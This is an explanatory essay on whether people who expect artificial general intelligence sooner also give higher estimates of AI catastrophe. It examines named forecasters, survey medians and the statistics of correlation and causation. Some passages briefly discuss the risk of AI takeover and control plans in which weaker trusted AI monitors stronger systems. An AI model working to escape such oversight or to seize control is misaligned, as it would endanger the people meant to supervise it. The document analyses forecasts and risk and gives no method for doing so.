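# What well-known exceptions show about the link between AI timelines and AI risk estimates

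## The claimed link and the people cited against it

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly argue about the year in which AI will match humans across most kinds of work and the chance that it will end in catastrophe for humanity. They call the first a timeline and the second a risk estimate, or p(doom) in the field's slang. Many observers think that people who expect powerful AI sooner also tend to fear it more.

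People usually object to the claimed link by naming someone who doesn't fit it. One example is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and looks forward to it. People cite Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, as an example of the opposite case, in which AI arrives late and is very dangerous. How much these examples count against the link depends on exactly what link is being claimed and how people came to choose the examples.

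### What the two numbers measure

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level, usually the year by which they give it a 50% chance of doing so. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the work people do. At an industry event in Barcelona in March 2025, Kurzweil repeated that AGI would arrive by 2029, according to the machine-made transcripts in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025). A person who gives a single year may still consider a very wide range of years plausible. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, put the 10th percentile of his forecast for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) at 2027 and the 90th at 2195.

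AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Kurzweil sets a higher bar, requiring an AI to equal or beat people at everything they can do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI for them as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

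Forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Sarma and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer (half of the answers earlier, half later) was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A newspaper might well call either milestone AGI, though the two dates are 69 years apart. Even under one definition, framing the question differently can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about both timelines and risk.

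A risk estimate is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people lose control of their future. Some estimates cover a set period. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. In 2024 he gave more than 50% as his own impression, before taking other people's views into account. In the Fortune article, Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind, said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that was guessing.

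Speakers also differ in what they count as the catastrophe. Elon Musk told an investment summit in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither phrase has to mean extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential.

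In April 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of extinction at only about 20%. A writer could accurately quote either figure as his estimate of AI risk, depending on which outcome they were counting.

### The account, and why people find it plausible

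People who expect AGI sooner tend to give higher risk estimates, a pattern called the timeline-risk link. The timeline-driven account is the further claim that a person's timeline partly determines their risk estimate, so the same person's estimate would rise if they came to expect AGI sooner.

The main reason to believe this is that the earlier powerful AI arrives, the less prepared we will be. Learning to control it takes research, and passing laws and staffing inspectorates takes years. Sarma and colleagues make a version of this point about institutions. Some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their preparation, or events might overtake it entirely.

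There is also some plain arithmetic. Suppose that the catastrophe in question needs AGI first. Then

P(catastrophe by 2056) = P(AGI by 2056) × P(catastrophe by 2056, given AGI by 2056)

Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2056, and puts the last factor at 20%, gets a risk estimate of 18%. Someone with the same 20% who gives AGI only a 50% chance by then gets 10%. They are equally worried about what AGI would do and differ only on how likely it is to exist by the deadline. This effect mostly disappears for a risk estimate with no deadline, leaving only the argument from preparation to support the link.

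Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has described his AI timeline as one input to his risk estimate. In July 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two probabilities gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate.

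### The four combinations

Timelines can be split at the middle into early and late, and risk estimates into low and high. If the link holds, most people should have either an early timeline and a high risk estimate or a late timeline and a low one. The exceptions are short-timeline optimists, who expect AGI early but give a low risk estimate, and long-timeline pessimists, who expect AGI late but give a high one.

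The table below uses two medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers as its midpoints. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and their median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%. The table includes only people who have made a dated statement of their own on both timeline and risk.

| | Low risk estimate | High risk estimate |
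|---|---|---|
| Early timeline | Ray Kurzweil (March 2025): AGI by 2029; "overall I am optimistic", no number | Yoshua Bengio (July 2023): 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade; about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo (April 2025): scenario set in 2027; 70% to 80% |
| Late timeline | No entry. Usual candidate: Yann LeCun, whose figure of under 0.01% (April 2024) has no year for AGI beside it | No entry. Usual candidate: Nick Bostrom around 2014, whose best-known claim has neither a year nor a probability |

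The late row is empty, so it is hard to argue from. Even the top row is less reliable than it looks.

Kurzweil gives one of the firmest dates in this field, but he expresses his view of the risk as a general attitude rather than a number. In October 2024 his interviewer, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, presented him with odds that Diamandis attributed to Musk and Hinton, of 80% that AI turns out great for humanity and 20% that "we're screwed". (A moment later Diamandis described the same 20% as AI being "disruptive", which is a much milder outcome.) Kurzweil replied that there would be problems, that fire warms people and also burns them, and that AI would help deal with the problems it creates. The 20% came from Diamandis, and Kurzweil gave no figure of his own, so it is wrong to quote it as his estimate.

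His tone has been steady for years. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he called AI potentially an existential risk and added that, historically, technology has helped people more than it has harmed them. That puts him on the low side by temperament, but it is unclear whether he would put the risk at 1% or 10%. At 10%, he would be above a 5% cutoff and so would not be an exception.

Kokotajlo gave his risk estimate of 70% to 80% in an interview about a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves AI. A scenario describes one possible course of events, which is a weaker claim than naming a year by which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving.

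LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is a clear case only on risk. Field opens by contrasting his estimate of effectively zero with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99%. LeCun has also said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. His doubts about current methods are well known, but they don't include a date, so anyone citing him as an example of a late timeline first has to supply a year. Yampolskiy's 99% doesn't come with a date either.

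Many people nevertheless combine late timelines with low risk estimates. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". That statement combines a late timeline, a lack of worry, and the inference from one to the other. The percentage is rough, since only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed answered, but it is large for a view with no famous proponent.

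The evidence on Bostrom is weaker. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised his book as arguing that true AI, if anyone achieves it, might pose a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. That claim is about how bad the outcome could be, and a person could hold it while expecting AGI in 2030 or 2130 and putting the risk at 1% or 90%. Bostrom is supposed to complete the case against the claimed link as a pessimist with long timelines, but that description of him still needs documenting.

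Whether a risk estimate counts as high also depends on the comparison group. In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 people who work on existential risk, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median year for AGI was 2033. Musk's risk estimate of 10% to 20% is higher than the AI researchers' but lower than this group's. Diamandis reported in October 2024 that Musk expected AGI in 2025, which is early by either group's standard. Musk therefore fits the link between short timelines and high risk estimates when compared with the AI researchers, but not when compared with the survey respondents.

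Kurzweil has had a similar experience over time, because he kept his forecast of AGI by 2029 while the people around him changed theirs. By his own account, about 80% of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought AGI would take a century. In 2024, Diamandis called Kurzweil's forecast conservative.

### Two opposite arguments from the same names

Some people conclude from a table like this that the timeline-driven account is false. They argue that if early timelines raised risk estimates, Kurzweil should be frightened, since he has expected AGI by 2029 for a quarter of a century, but he is not. A well-documented pessimist with a long timeline would strengthen their argument by showing that people can reach a high risk estimate without expecting AGI soon.

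Other people take the same names as evidence that the link holds. They say Kurzweil is cited so often because hardly anyone else combines timelines as short as his with as much optimism. In their view, people call him an exception only because short timelines usually go with higher risk estimates.

Both sides infer too much from a few well-known names. People who cite Kurzweil as a refutation treat the link as universal, but the claim is only that timelines are one of the things that affect a risk estimate. People who dismiss him as an oddity assume that short-timeline optimists are rare, but they have not counted them. A handful of people who became known for other reasons cannot show how common such optimists are overall.

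They are missing a correlation, a measure of how far two quantities move together across a group. It runs from −1 to +1, and a value near zero means that knowing one quantity is little help in guessing the other. If timelines are written as years, the link would appear as a negative correlation, with later years tending to go with lower risk estimates.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half have early timelines and half have late ones. If 35 of the 50 early people give high risk estimates and 35 of the 50 late people give low ones, timelines and risk estimates are clearly correlated, with 30 exceptions. If instead 25 people fall into each of the four combinations, the correlation is zero. One could produce the same table from either group by picking one or two names for each combination.

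Even a strong correlation between timelines and risk estimates doesn't show what causes it. Timelines might affect risk estimates, in which case persuading someone that AGI was ten years nearer would change their risk estimate even if nothing else in their thinking changed. But frightened people might instead read early dates into ambiguous evidence, or some third factor might influence both timelines and risk estimates.

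Field's survey suggests a candidate for the third thing. Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. Agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about was highly correlated with other beliefs in the survey. A person who pictures a tool may put AGI far off and also shrug at the danger, without either opinion having caused the other. (Field also reports that the "tool" group prefers shorter timelines, which is easy to misread. It refers to how soon those respondents want AGI built, and not to when they expect it.)

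Finding no correlation would not show that timelines have no effect on risk estimates, either. If people who build AI expect it early but also trust their own precautions, that trust could offset the effect of their short timelines. Field's industry respondents agreed slightly less than the academics that AGI is too far off to worry about, and slightly more that people overstate the catastrophic risks. This fits the pattern, but there were only about 18 industry respondents, so it is a hint at most.

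Judging an argument from exceptions therefore starts with the exact wording of the claim, which determines whether a single contrary case can refute it. The next steps are to estimate how many exceptions a real link would leave in any group, correct for who gets heard, and compare the premises behind two people's numbers. The last step is to look at the most direct evidence, which comes from surveys that compare many people at one time and studies that track how the same people's risk estimates change when their timelines do.

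## Stating the claim: what one exception can and cannot refute

People use the slogan "short timelines, high p(doom)" for three different claims. The world claim is that catastrophe is more likely if AGI arrives earlier. The mind claim, or timeline-driven account, is that a person who comes to expect AGI earlier will raise their risk estimate. The population claim is that in some group, such as all AI researchers, differences in timelines account for a stated share of the differences in risk estimates. Statisticians usually measure that share by squaring the correlation, so a correlation of −0.3 would mean that timelines account for 9% of the variation in risk estimates.

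Each of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose AGI in 2030 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2060. A researcher who thinks nobody can ever control a superintelligence might still put the risk at 95% for both dates. The world claim would then be true, but the mind claim would be false of her. People might also grow more frightened as the expected date gets closer, even if extra decades would not have made AGI any safer. They would be mistaken, but the mind claim would be true of them.

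The population claim depends on how much the group's timelines vary. If every forecaster in a group expects AGI in 2035, timelines can't account for any of their disagreement about risk, even if each of them would give a much higher risk estimate on learning that AGI would arrive in 2028. In another group, timelines might account for a large share of the disagreement without influencing anyone's risk estimate, because some other belief (such as the view of AI as a controllable tool in Field's survey) affects both timelines and risk estimates.

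Kurzweil's optimism is not direct evidence on the world claim, because that claim is about AI, not about forecasters. If we treat him as an expert, the useful evidence would be whether he thinks AGI in 2029 is more dangerous than AGI in 2059. He could be generally hopeful and give either answer.

### How the danger depends on the arrival date

The previous section's formula treats all arrival dates before the deadline alike. A fuller version takes each possible year t up to 2100 separately and adds up the results:

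P(catastrophe by 2100) = Σ P(AGI arrives in year t) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given arrival in year t)

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who posts as elifland, did a similar sum over five arrival periods and got 50.45%, close to the 50% he started with.

The sum covers both reasons already given for expecting a link. An earlier timeline moves probability from after 2100 into the period the estimate covers. It also moves probability into years that follow less preparation, when the conditional risk (the second factor in each product) may be higher.

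In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to quantify that second factor for the arrival of superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI. He first asked how likely a catastrophe would be if superintelligence appeared in 2022. He thought the risk might be 90% or more with no work at all on alignment (making AI pursue beneficial goals). The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated about 10% for this century, assuming humanity would make a serious effort first. McAleese chose 50%, between the two, and called it very uncertain. He then guessed that each year of alignment research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, bringing it close to zero after 50 years, in about 2072.

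The table below applies his schedule to two hypothetical forecasters. To keep the sum short, it allows only three arrival dates.

| Arrival | Conditional risk on McAleese's schedule | Early forecaster's probability of this date | Late forecaster's probability of this date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 42% | 70% | 20% |
| 2050 | 22% | 20% | 40% |
| After 2100 | about 0% | 10% | 40% |
| **Total risk** | | **33.8%** | **17.2%** |

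The early forecaster's risk estimate is about twice the late forecaster's, although they agree on how dangerous superintelligence would be in any given year. The gap comes entirely from preparation. Dropping the 2100 deadline wouldn't change either estimate, because on this schedule the problem is solved well before then. In the previous section's example, by contrast, the gap between 18% and 10% came entirely from the window.

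McAleese argued that the guesses in his schedule only needed to be right to within a factor of ten or so, because he was comparing risks that differ by much more than that. This is fair when he compares his one point a year with the yearly risk of 0.003% that he attributed to asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers combined, since the first is about 300 times the second. But the link between timelines and risk depends on the slope itself, so an error of a factor of ten matters a great deal. Arrival in 2030 is 30 points more dangerous than arrival in 2060 if the slope is one point a year, but only 3 points more dangerous if it is a tenth of a point, and few people state their risk estimates that precisely.

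The straight line is also a guess. McAleese noted that returns might diminish once researchers have solved the easier problems, in which case risk would fall quickly at first and then level off. He also expected alignment work to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, since researchers can then experiment on systems that resemble it. If most of the useful work happens in the last few years before superintelligence arrives, an early arrival reduces preparation by less than the number of lost years would suggest.

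*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought thought it "quite likely" that the risk of AI takeover is lower in the later worlds, because the safety field will have grown and several relevant sciences will have advanced by then. Forethought also expects AI to improve more slowly if full automation comes later. Slower improvement would help because the main safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, and a very fast jump in ability would leave the weaker systems too far behind to do this.

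Later AGI may not be safer. The reason Forethought found most convincing is that by 2045, developers may have replaced current training methods with less safe ones. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from current methods, which train systems on human writing first. This gives the systems a deep understanding of human values and may make it easier to train them to act on those values. It would probably be harder to teach human goals to a system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games.

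McAleese worried that as chips get cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence, including small ones with no safety staff. It then becomes harder for them to coordinate and for inspectors to find them. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. He also pointed out that a war between great powers, or just worse relations, could set off a technological race. A long wait gives more time for either to happen.

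His paper is also easy to misquote on *total* existential risk. He thought delaying superintelligence might raise it, because humanity would have to face engineered pandemics and other new technologies without superintelligence's help. Using Ord's figures, he put those other technological risks at about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. This is an argument about whether to want a delay. It gives no reason to think AI itself becomes more dangerous with time, so it doesn't affect a risk estimate that counts only catastrophes caused by AI.

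The answer can also depend on which AI catastrophe a person is counting. Two contributors to Forethought's note guessed the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming AI itself does not take over. One gave 24% if AI arrives in 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045, and the other gave about 20%, 13.5% and 20%. Both put the risk lowest for 2035. A sudden early arrival makes a coup easier, while a late one makes China more likely to get there first, which both contributors thought would make extreme concentration of power more likely. For other disasters, such as war and engineered pandemics, both thought the risk rises with delay, one from 3% to 5% and the other from 1.5% to 4.5%. They said many of these numbers were guesses. Still, someone who counts any permanent loss of control by ordinary people as doom could accept all of Forethought's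 reasoning and not see the risk fall steadily with later arrival.

The mind claim doesn't follow from the world claim, because people who change their timelines usually change other beliefs too. Someone might move her timeline from 2050 to 2030 after deciding that current methods will be enough to reach AGI. If she also thinks those methods are unusually safe, her estimate of the risk if AGI arrives in 2030 may fall as her probability of that date rises, so her total risk estimate could go up or down.

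### Always, usually or sometimes

"People who expect AGI soon are afraid of it" doesn't specify how many of them are afraid. Everyday generalisations often leave this out. For example, people accept that birds lay eggs, even though male birds don't. The table below gives five versions of the claim, each with a different quantity, and shows whether a single well-documented exception would refute it.

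| Form | The claim in full | One short-timeline optimist | One long-timeline pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Everyone with an early timeline gives a high risk estimate, and everyone with a late timeline gives a low one | Refutes it | Refutes it |
| Sufficient | An early timeline is enough to give a person a high risk estimate | Refutes it | Does not refute it |
| Necessary | Nobody has a high risk estimate without an early timeline | Does not refute it | Refutes it |
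| On average | People with early timelines give higher risk estimates on average than people with late ones | Does not refute it | Does not refute it |
| For some people | Some people's risk estimates are high partly because their timelines are early | Does not refute it | Does not refute it |

A single exception can refute some of these claims. If someone says that anybody who truly expected AGI by 2029 would be terrified, they are claiming that an early timeline is sufficient for alarm. Kurzweil is a fair counterexample, though he would be a stronger one if he had given a numerical risk estimate. He is irrelevant to the claim that an early timeline is necessary for alarm, which can only be refuted by a pessimist with a long timeline.

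Finding a long-timeline pessimist is harder if the risk estimate has a deadline. Someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance by 2050 can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of an AGI-caused catastrophe by 2050, however dangerous they think AGI is. If the deadline is near enough, this arithmetic rules out high risk estimates from people with long timelines, so a lack of exceptions would not be evidence about how people think. A fair search for long-timeline pessimists has to use risk estimates with no deadline, or with a deadline well after they expect AGI.

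Most people who believe in the link mean something like the average version, which no single person can refute or confirm. Kokotajlo has an early scenario and a high risk estimate, which fits the link, but a group with no link would also include people like him. In the previous section's example, 70 of 100 people fit the pattern in a group with a clear link, and 50 of 100 fit it in a group with no link. A person picked at random is therefore only 1.4 times as likely to fit the pattern in the first group as in the second, so one person who fits is weak evidence for the link, and weaker still if that person was picked for being famous.

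The claim about some people is the only one in the table that a single case can establish. Bengio described his expectation of human-level AI within a decade as one of the inputs to his 20% risk estimate. If he is right about his own reasoning, the claim is true, and people with early timelines and low risk estimates can't refute it, however many there are. But the claim is very weak, and someone who falls back on it after hearing about Kurzweil has given up most of what made the link interesting.

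Psychologists call using one person to dispute a claim about averages a "man who" argument. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross discussed the habit in *Human Inference* (1980). The public radio station WFIU (2024) gave the example of a drug that helps 90% of the people who try it, and a listener who objects that he knows a man who tried it and nothing happened. The objection doesn't refute the claim, which already implies that the drug fails one person in ten.

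Such stories are still persuasive. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an experiment by Borgida and Nisbett in which recommendations from a handful of other students influenced undergraduates' choices of future courses, but average ratings from hundreds of students did not.

In the drug example, we can compare the man's case with a known success rate. In the debate about AI, people often cite Kurzweil when nobody has mentioned any figure for the link between timelines and risk estimates, so his case takes the place of statistics rather than outweighing them.

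### Does a cause have to work on everyone?

A critic might accept this about averages but object that if early timelines make people raise their risk estimates, they should do so in everyone. Philosophers have debated more generally whether a cause must have its effect in everyone, mostly using smoking as the example.

David Hume held that causes are invariably followed by their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) explains that this would rule out smoking as a cause of lung cancer, since many smokers never get it. Many later philosophers have said instead that a cause changes the probability of its effect. On that view, someone who expects advanced AI soon but thinks the risk is low does not refute the claim that short timelines cause high risk estimates, just as a smoker without cancer does not refute the claim that smoking causes cancer.

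Comparing everyone who has the cause with everyone who lacks it can still mislead. Suppose that 50 people work in the AI industry and 50 in universities. In the industry, 40 have early timelines, and 30% of them give high risk estimates, compared with 20% of the 10 with late timelines. In the universities, only 10 have early timelines, and 70% of them give high estimates, compared with 60% of the 40 with late timelines. Early timelines go with higher estimates in both places. Yet when the two groups are combined, only 38% of the people with early timelines give high estimates, compared with 52% of those with late timelines. This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the people with early timelines work in the industry, where high estimates are less common whatever a person's timeline.

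Nancy Cartwright's remedy in 1979 was to compare like with like. She proposed that C causes E only if

P(E | C & B) > P(E | not-C & B) for every background context B

where a background context is a full list of which other causes of E are present and which are absent. Here C is an early timeline, E is a high risk estimate, and B covers where a person works, how hard they think alignment is, how far they trust the AI companies, and so on. The example above passes Cartwright's test if workplace is the only other thing that matters.

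John Dupré objected in 1984 that "every" is too strict. Imagine a very rare gene that makes smoking *protect* its carriers against lung cancer. In that one context smoking lowers the probability of cancer, so by Cartwright's definition smoking would not cause lung cancer, even if it made cancer far more likely for everybody else. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, added that nobody can rule out such a lucky minority, so nobody would have any reason to believe that smoking causes cancer. He suggested averaging over the contexts, weighted by how common each one is:

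Σ P(E | C & B) × P(B) > Σ P(E | not-C & B) × P(B)

A randomised trial measures this kind of average, because it spreads the background factors evenly between the two groups.

Ellery Eells defended the stricter standard and added that every causal claim is about a particular population. On his account, smoking would be a negative cause of cancer among carriers of the gene, a positive cause among everyone else, and a "mixed" cause in the whole population.

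Some people may see advanced AI as humanity's best protection against other disasters, including those caused by weaker AI, so an earlier date might make them calmer. They would be the equivalent of people with the rare gene. Suppose they are 10% of the population, and that an early timeline lowers their chance of giving a high risk estimate from 20% to 10%. Among the other 90%, it raises the chance from 40% to 50%. Averaged over everyone, an early timeline raises the chance from 38% to 46%. Dupré would say that early timelines cause high risk estimates in this population. Under Cartwright's definition, they would not, and Eells would call them a mixed cause.

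Even on the stricter view, a single exception does not refute the timeline-driven account. Among the 90% in this example, half of the people with early timelines still give low risk estimates. That is consistent with Cartwright's and Eells's views, because the early timeline raised their chance of a high estimate too. To refute the account on the strict view, a critic has to find a whole *context* in which an early timeline fails to raise that chance. In Kurzweil's case, that means showing that people who share his other beliefs are no more worried when they expect AGI early than when they expect it late.

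In practice nobody could check the strict version. Dupré calculated that 31 relevant yes-or-no factors would divide humanity into about 2 billion contexts, a number comparable to the world's population, so many contexts would contain nobody. Surveys of AI experts have this problem with far fewer factors, since seven yes-or-no beliefs make 128 contexts, more than the 111 respondents in Field's survey.

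The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as largely about how to use the word "cause". Cartwright's critics and defenders could agree on every probability in the example above and still describe it differently. Dupré's usage is more convenient for an argument about Kurzweil because it matches both ordinary speech and what a study can measure. On his view, finding a minority for whom the effect is reversed adds to the claim about the whole population without refuting it. Eells's usage is helpful because it makes people specify whom they are talking about, and a claim about "people who work on existential risk" is easier to test than one about "people".

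### The estimate that nobody observes

Kurzweil's example does not refute the mind claim, which is about how a person's risk estimate would change with their timeline. His calm is evidence only about his current estimate, so the claim could still be true of everyone, including him.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the difficulty in a form that fits this case well. Call the person u. Let Y_early(u) be the risk estimate that u would give with an early timeline, and Y_late(u) the estimate that u would give with a late one. The effect of the early timeline on u is the difference:

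Y_early(u) − Y_late(u)

At any one time a person has only one timeline, so we can observe only one of these numbers. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Suppose an optimist expects AGI in 2029 and gives a 4% risk, but would give 1% if he expected AGI in 2080. His early timeline has quadrupled his risk estimate, so he is an example of the mind claim even though he counts as an exception to the link. Suppose a pessimist also expects AGI in 2029 but gives a 60% risk, and would still give 60% if she expected AGI in 2080. Her timeline has no effect on her estimate, even though she looks like a typical case of someone with short timelines and a high p(doom). Readers who see only the published estimates of 4% and 60% can't tell which person's timeline affected their estimate.

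Holland's way around the problem is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. Some people have early timelines and others have late ones, and we can compare the two groups. The trouble is that the groups may have differed to begin with. He showed that if the effect is the same size for everyone, then

observed gap = true effect + difference the groups would have shown anyway

Suppose that expecting AGI early adds 5 points to anyone's risk estimate. Suppose also that the people who expect it early are keen on technology and would give only 5% if they expected it late, while the people who do expect it late give 15%. The early group's estimates then average 10%, which is 5 points below the late group's. A survey of this population would show earlier timelines going with lower risk estimates, even though the mind claim was true of every person in it.

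In an experiment, researchers avoid this by assigning people to groups at random. They can't assign people sincere beliefs about when AGI will arrive, but they could show a random half of them a persuasive argument for an early date. They can also compare a person's risk estimates before and after a change of timeline, or ask the person to estimate the risk assuming a different date. The before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else that matters has changed, and with AI something usually has. News that shortens a person's timeline is often also news about how well AI companies control their systems.

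Holland warned that if the effect varies a lot between people, even a carefully measured average may be irrelevant to a particular person. For example, a large study could find that earlier timelines raise risk estimates by five points on average, but Kurzweil's own estimate might not change at all if he came to expect AGI in 2060.

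## How many exceptions a real link leaves

A link that holds only on average leaves room for exceptions, and a stronger link leaves fewer. Among the 59 people who work on existential risk and answered the February 2026 survey, the correlation between a person's year for AGI and their risk estimate was −0.25. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, we measure how early a timeline is instead of its year, which makes the correlation, ρ (rho), +0.25.

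Getting from ρ to a number of exceptions takes an assumption about how people's answers are spread. The usual choice is the bivariate normal distribution, in which timelines and risk estimates each follow a bell curve and a plot of the whole group looks like an oval cloud. Under that assumption,

share of exceptions = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

where arcsin(ρ) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is ρ. The formula takes the group's own medians as the dividing lines. It follows from a result that Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces back to Stieltjes in 1889: the share of people below both medians is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. By symmetry the same share is above both, and the exceptions are whoever remains.

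The figures below come from the formula and not from any survey.

| Correlation ρ | Share of the variation in risk estimates that timelines account for (ρ²) | Exceptions per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 47 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 23 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 14 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

Among 100 people, a correlation of 0.25 would leave 42 exceptions, only 8 fewer than if there were no link. In a group of 59, it would leave about 25, including about 12 short-timeline optimists, compared with 29 or 30 if there were no link. Chance alone typically moves the count in a group that size by about four, so someone who only counted exceptions could easily miss the link. The first section's example of a clear link, with 30 exceptions in 100 people, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59.

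We can derive the formula by plotting the group with earliness on the horizontal axis and everything else that affects risk estimates, such as trust in AI companies, on the vertical axis. If we scale the axes suitably, the cloud of points is round, so every direction from the centre contains the same share of people. Two lines run through the centre: a vertical one that separates early timelines from late ones, and another that separates high risk estimates from low ones. If timelines are unrelated to risk estimates, the second line is horizontal, and the two lines cut the cloud into four equal quarters, two of which contain the exceptions.

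As the link gets stronger, the second line tilts towards the first and narrows the two slices that contain the exceptions. At a correlation of 0.25, it tilts by 14.5 degrees. Each slice shrinks from 90 degrees to 75.5, and together they cover 151 degrees, or 42% of the circle. At 0.5, the line tilts by 30 degrees, so each slice shrinks to 60 degrees and together they cover a third of the circle.

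Some exceptions remain until the correlation is perfect. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 removes about 3 exceptions per 100 people, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the last 14. Even at 0.9, other beliefs account for 19% of the variation in risk estimates, and a small difference in those beliefs can put someone near the middle on the other side of it.

At a correlation of 0.25, many people with extremely early timelines still give risk estimates below the median. Someone whose timeline is one standard deviation early (earlier than about 84% of the group) has an expected risk estimate only a quarter of a standard deviation above the median, and other influences scatter the actual estimates around that point by almost a full standard deviation. About 40% of such people therefore fall below the median. Among people two standard deviations early (earlier than about 98% of the group), 30% still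 do.

### People far from the middle

Many of these exceptions are too slight for anyone to cite in an argument. Someone who expects AGI a year before the group's median date and puts the risk one point below the group's median estimate counts as an exception. The people who do get cited are more like someone who is in both the quarter of the group with the earliest timelines and the quarter with the lowest risk estimates.

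If there were no link, 62 or 63 out of 1,000 people would be early and unworried. Meyer gives a series for calculating the number when there is a link, which starts from this figure and adds corrections in rising powers of the correlation, ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, the first correction removes about 25 people from the early and unworried group and adds about 25 to the early and very worried group. The second adds between one and two people to each group, and the later corrections make little difference. That leaves about 39 people who are early and unworried, and about 89 who are early and very worried.

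So the second kind of person is a bit more than twice as common as the first, a difference that anyone who counted all 1,000 would notice. But at 39 per 1,000, a field of 2,000 would still contain almost 80 striking short-timeline optimists and as many striking long-timeline pessimists. A writer who needed one or two of either could easily find them, even though the link was real.

### Which group supplies the middle

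Dario Amodei's position, like Musk's, depends on the comparison group, because the dividing lines are each group's own medians. Grey and Segerie list his risk estimate as 10% to 25%, in a second-hand table without dates. That whole range is above the 5% median of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, but none of it is above the 25% median of the 59 people who work on existential risk, who were asked about catastrophe from any cause. If his timeline is early by both groups' standards, as those of people who run leading AI laboratories tend to be, he fits the link among the researchers. Among the existential-risk group, he is a short-timeline optimist, or exactly on the line if we use his upper figure.

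AI Impacts, which runs the researcher survey, collected a new round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median risk estimate had doubled to 10%, and the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people had moved from 2047 to 2042. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the risk estimates in that round as 1%, 10% and 25%. Amodei's lower figure therefore matches the researchers' new median, and his upper figure matches their upper quartile.

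The table below classifies four hypothetical people by each group's medians. The definitions of AGI differ. The existential-risk group had to consider AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, which is less demanding than automating every task.

| Person's AGI date and risk estimate | AI researchers, 2023 (2047; 5%) | AI researchers, December 2024 (2042; 10%) | People working on existential risk, 2026 (2033; 25%) |
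|---|---|---|---|
| 2030; 8% | Fits the link | Short-timeline optimist | Short-timeline optimist |
| 2030; 15% | Fits the link | Fits the link | Short-timeline optimist |
| 2040; 40% | Fits the link | Fits the link | Long-timeline pessimist |
| 2045; 8% | Fits (early, high) | Fits (late, low) | Fits (late, low) |

The first person became an exception among AI researchers because other people changed their minds. The last person fits the link in all three groups, but for opposite reasons.

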